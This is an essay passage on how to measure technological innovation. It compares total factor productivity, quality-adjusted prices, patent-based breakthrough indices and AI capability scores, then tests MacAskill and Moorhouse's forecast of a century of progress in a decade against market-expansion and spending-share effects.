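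Missing growth in hotels and restaurants is not necessarily missing innovation. When a national chain opens a branch and takes customers from an old café, the customers presumably prefer it, so they benefit. But the chain already knew how to run such a restaurant in many other towns. Mokyr's test is whether anybody already had the knowledge, so the new branch does not count as an invention. Adding the full half point of missing growth to TFP growth would therefore improve the measure of living standards more than the measure of innovation.

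### Dating an advance

Cowen and Southwood (2019), in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, compare two inventions. Leonardo da Vinci designed a flying machine with flapping wings in 1485, and it had essentially no effect. The heavy mouldboard plough looked much less impressive, but it greatly raised the productivity of northern Europe's hard soils between the ninth and thirteenth centuries. A measure of innovation should give the plough far more weight, but it should not count farmers' purchases of ploughs over those four centuries as continued invention.

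Suppose a new plough raises a farm's output by half, and 5 of a region's 100 farms adopt it each year. The region's output then rises by 2.5% of its original level each year for 20 years, although the only invention came at the beginning. A second invention in year 15 would hardly affect the growth figures until farmers started to use it.

One remedy is to record the best methods in use separately from the average ones. The best method shows what people know, and the gap between the two shows how far that knowledge has spread. Kelly and Ó Gráda's logbooks provide such records for ships, since the navy and the East India Company probably sailed better ships than ordinary Atlantic merchants. This only partly works, because nobody can tell how important an advance is until people have had time to use it, so any estimate of the current pace of innovation is provisional.

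### Scale, inputs and lost markets

Losing trade can lower productivity, but it rarely destroys knowledge, so a measure of knowledge should not fall when an army closes a road. Mokyr describes how the southern Netherlands became more prosperous than ever in the early sixteenth century, before soldiers and heavy taxes imposed from Madrid devastated the region. The Dutch Republic escaped that fate, but its growth ended in the eighteenth century because of war debt, its neighbours' trade barriers and privileged groups at home. A TFP series for either place would show technology going backwards, although most of the weavers and shipwrights presumably knew as much as before.

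We can leave out the effects of scale by comparing an old method and a new one at the same size. Suppose a new furnace saves 10% of the fuel in a small ironworks and 40% in a large one. If the average ironworks grows from small to large, the average saving rises from 10% to 40% with no further invention. A careful measure would include both figures, since neither size is the correct one. The advantage of a new training method for language models can also depend on the size of the training run. The comparison should also hold the mix of inputs fixed, so that an increase in the number of machines in a factory is not mistaken for an improvement in the machines.

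### Giving advances the right weight

AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, laboratory methods would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to match what AlphaFold did in one year. Measured by the number of protein structures, that is 80 years of progress in one. But biologists chose which proteins to study in the laboratory because they expected to learn something from them, and many of the 200 million would not have been worth studying that way. AlphaFold also mainly predicts a protein's final shape, which leaves much of its behaviour unexplained.

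Valuing an advance by what it would once have cost can give even stranger results. Mokyr cites a half-joking calculation by Brad DeLong that a new iPhone built with the technology of 1957 would cost $150 trillion and use 30 times the world's present supply of electricity. Nobody in 1957 would have paid that much, so the phone is not a $150 trillion improvement. Its price today understates its value to many buyers, who would have paid more. The proper weight lies between the two and depends on how much people would have given up to have the phone.

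Patent counts avoid prices altogether, but they give every patent the same weight. In 2021 Bryan Kelly (a different Kelly from the historian of watches and ships) and three co-authors proposed a better method in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*. They compared the wording of each American patent with the wording of earlier and later ones. A patent scores highly if it resembles little that came before it and much that came after:

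importance = similarity to later patents ÷ similarity to earlier patents

If a patent has a similarity of 0.3 to later patents and 0.1 to earlier ones, it scores 3. A copy filed when other patents already use the same words might score 0.3 ÷ 0.3, or 1. Kelly and his co-authors called the highest-scoring patents breakthroughs. Their index starts in 1840 and shows waves of invention that fit the usual history, with electricity and transport in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communications after 1980.

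This method comes closer than TFP to measuring new knowledge. A new road or a lower tariff does not raise a patent's score directly, but a field that suddenly attracts many inventors, perhaps because its market has grown, will produce many later patents that resemble the early ones. The method also misses unpatented inventions, and a recent patent can't be scored until years of later patents are available. The score measures influence on other inventors, not usefulness.

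### Comparing the candidates

Engineering measures record what a machine can do, such as how many transistors fit on a chip or how fast a ship sails in a given wind. They are not easily distorted by trade or bookkeeping, but they use different units, so we cannot add them together. AI capability scores depend on how much weight each test gets, and they also rise when a developer trains a larger model with familiar methods.

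| Measure | Counts better and new goods | Separates invention from adoption | Excludes scale and extra inputs | Weights advances by importance | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP | Partly | No | Inputs only | Yes, by market value | Includes gains from larger markets |
| TFP corrected for scale and allocation | Partly | No | Mostly | Yes, by market value | Relies on uncertain estimates of markups and returns to scale |
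| Quality-adjusted prices | Yes | No | No | Yes, by spending | Prices also fall for reasons other than invention |
| Engineering performance | One feature at a time | Yes, for the best machine | Yes, in a controlled test | No | Different fields have no common unit |
| Patent counts | If patented | Yes | Mostly | No | Trivial patents count as much as great ones |
| Breakthrough patents | If patented | Yes | Mostly | By influence on later patents | Needs years of hindsight |
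| AI capability scores | Only skills that are tested | Yes, for the best model | No | By choice of tests | The scale is arbitrary |

Whichever measure we choose, we also have to compare it with research effort, as Bloom and colleagues did with TFP growth, because the pace of innovation can stay steady while each researcher achieves less. Cowen and Southwood similarly find in their survey that many measures of progress per person are slowing while many measures of total progress are doing well.

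### Whether to give up on TFP

In his 2017 article Mokyr urges students of technology to give up what he calls "TFP-fetishism". He argues that GDP, on which TFP is based, was designed for an economy of wheat and steel. Services now make up 70% to 80% of output in rich countries, and statisticians struggle to measure a better diagnosis or a more convenient way to shop. Much of digital technology does not enter the figures at all. He also says that the gap between TFP and real technological change is growing, because rapid innovation produces the goods that statisticians measure worst. If he is right, the fall in American economic growth from 3.2% a year in 1970–2006 to 1.4% in 2006–2016, which the economist Robert Gordon emphasises, is weak evidence that innovation has slowed.

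There is good evidence that official figures miss some innovation, but weaker evidence that they miss more than they used to. Aghion and colleagues found that the growth missing from official figures did not accelerate much after 2005, so it does not explain the slowdown. Their study covered only private businesses and could detect an improvement only if it took sales from older products, so it could miss a free online encyclopaedia or a better public health service. Their result therefore does not refute Mokyr's claim, but it is evidence against it for a large part of the economy.

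Some errors also make growth look too fast. GDP leaves out the cooking, cleaning and childcare that people do at home, which Cowen and Southwood estimate was worth about 37% of American GDP in 1965 and 23% in 2017. If we add this work to both years, total production grew about 0.2 percentage points a year more slowly than GDP. Part of the measured growth came from families buying meals and childcare they used to provide themselves. This is a change in the division of labour, but GDP counts the whole restaurant meal as new output even if the family ate just as well before.

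Cowen and Southwood nevertheless see a strong case for starting with productivity. Economic value gives the plough more weight than the flapping wings without requiring a panel of historians to rank inventions. Productivity also captures modest advances that help other ideas spread, such as cheaper paper and better bookkeeping. These are good reasons to use TFP to measure how far innovation and everything that came with it raised production over several decades, but not to judge the pace of invention this year, when people have barely begun to use the newest ideas.

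### Linear on one scale, exponential on another

Even a perfect ranking of technologies from worst to best would not show how fast they were improving. Ord illustrates this with chess Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If a program gains 50 points a year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds of beating an opponent who never improves grow exponentially, by a factor of 1.33 each year. The rating is the logarithm of the program's underlying strength, so whether chess programs appear to improve linearly or exponentially depends on the scale as well as on the programs.

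The choice of scale also affects r, the returns to research. If we measured technology by the square of the usual number, every doubling would become a fourfold rise, and r would be twice as large. The rule that an explosion on fixed hardware needs r above 1 applies when we measure technology by the efficiency of AI software. To apply a similar rule to scores on an intelligence test, we would first have to work out how much extra research each doubling of the score brings.

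A change of scale can affect whether progress is faster than exponential, but not whether a model of AI progress reaches infinity at a finite date. If a program's strength would grow past every limit before a certain date, so would its Elo rating, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit.

The rule fails when one of the scales has a ceiling. Suppose an AI system goes from one failure in 10 tasks to one in 100 and then one in 1,000. The average number of tasks between failures rises tenfold each time, while the success rate goes from 90% to 99% to 99.9%. The average could go to infinity when the success rate reached 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, behaves somewhat like the time between failures. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's test,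 but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

Ord suggests also measuring the "generation time", which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to the better one it helps to build. This has an obvious unit. If each round of improvement takes at least a week, for example, only a finite number of rounds can fit into a year, so progress could be extremely fast but could not reach infinity in that time, however much each round adds. A few months of accelerating growth would not show whether progress will reach infinity either. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the next looks explosive, but if the rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, progress never reaches infinity.

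### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years, starting soon after AI systems together can do as much research as all human researchers. To show what such a decade would be like, they list developments from 1925 to 2025, including quantum theory, penicillin, the atomic bomb, the internet, and new political ideas such as universal human rights. They use "technological progress" in a very broad sense that includes scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances.

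Their calculation uses a much narrower unit, TFP. They assume that TFP would normally grow by 1.25% a year, so a century of progress is a 3.5-fold rise. (In a separate calculation they use 1.5%, which would make it 4.4-fold.) Their list of advances includes Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which did little for TFP, and omits large shops, which raised it. A decade could therefore bring a century of progress by one standard and not by the other.

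In their equation for the returns to research, MacAskill and Moorhouse set r at about 0.31, so research effort that grows by 4% a year produces TFP growth of 1.25%. Progress ten times as fast requires research effort to grow by 40% a year. To reach that pace at once, effort must also jump about 21.5-fold at the start, because they assume that researchers partly duplicate each other's work (λ is 0.75). Together, the jump and ten years of this growth raise research effort about 620-fold. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows 10-million-fold, which by their equation would bring more than three centuries of progress.

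Now suppose that part of the last century's TFP growth came from larger markets, in a constant proportion.

| Share of past TFP growth from larger markets | Rise in technology over a century | Research needed for a century of innovation in a decade | Research needed for the full 3.5-fold rise in TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5-fold | 620-fold | 620-fold |
| 30% | 2.4-fold | 620-fold | 3,200-fold |
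| 50% | 1.9-fold | 620-fold | 19,000-fold |

The third column does not change, because a smaller r also means that a century contained less innovation, and the two effects cancel. This error therefore does not affect the forecast in years, but each year brings less productivity growth. If half of past growth came from larger markets, a century of innovation would not quite double productivity. Matching the last century's full TFP growth through research alone would take 19,000 times the research effort. That is still far below 10-million-fold, even after the extra factor of ten that MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, so market expansion weakens their claim but does not refute it.

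Experiments are a more serious difficulty because some have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so extra researchers might eventually have almost nothing useful to do. In a note, MacAskill and Moorhouse try an equation in which progress rises with the logarithm of research effort. A 10-million-fold increase in effort then speeds up progress only about 13-fold, even though the equation leaves out the tendency of ideas to become harder to find. They accept that on these assumptions their case is no longer clear.

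They reply that slow fields need not hold back the average, since mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance enough to make up for medicine and particle physics. This works if progress means a list of discoveries, but it is much harder if progress means total factor productivity (TFP), because a field's contribution to TFP depends on how much people spend on what it improves. In the table, one part of the economy improves and everything else stays the same.

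| Share of spending on the part that improves | Improvement needed for a 3.5-fold rise in TFP, if the share stays constant | Largest possible rise in output, if people buy everything in fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12-fold | 2-fold |
| 25% | 150-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 10% | 280,000-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 5% | 76-billion-fold | 1.05-fold |

The last column is an extreme case, but farming has moved in that direction. Farmers became vastly more productive, but people did not want vastly more food, and agriculture shrank to less than 1% of American GDP. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention this problem in their notes. Their argument is stronger if better software and mathematics also improve the rest of the economy, for example by replacing slow laboratory work with simulations. The forecast then depends on how far such methods spread.

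MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish this "technology explosion" from an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that build more robots. In one of their examples, automated factories take two years to copy themselves and devote three-quarters of their capacity to doing so. The number of factories then doubles about every two and a half years, and output could rise 3.5-fold in under five years without any new designs. Anyone measuring innovation by GDP would count this as a century of progress. TFP would correctly show almost no progress, provided that statisticians counted every new factory and robot as an input and the larger economy brought no gains from specialisation.
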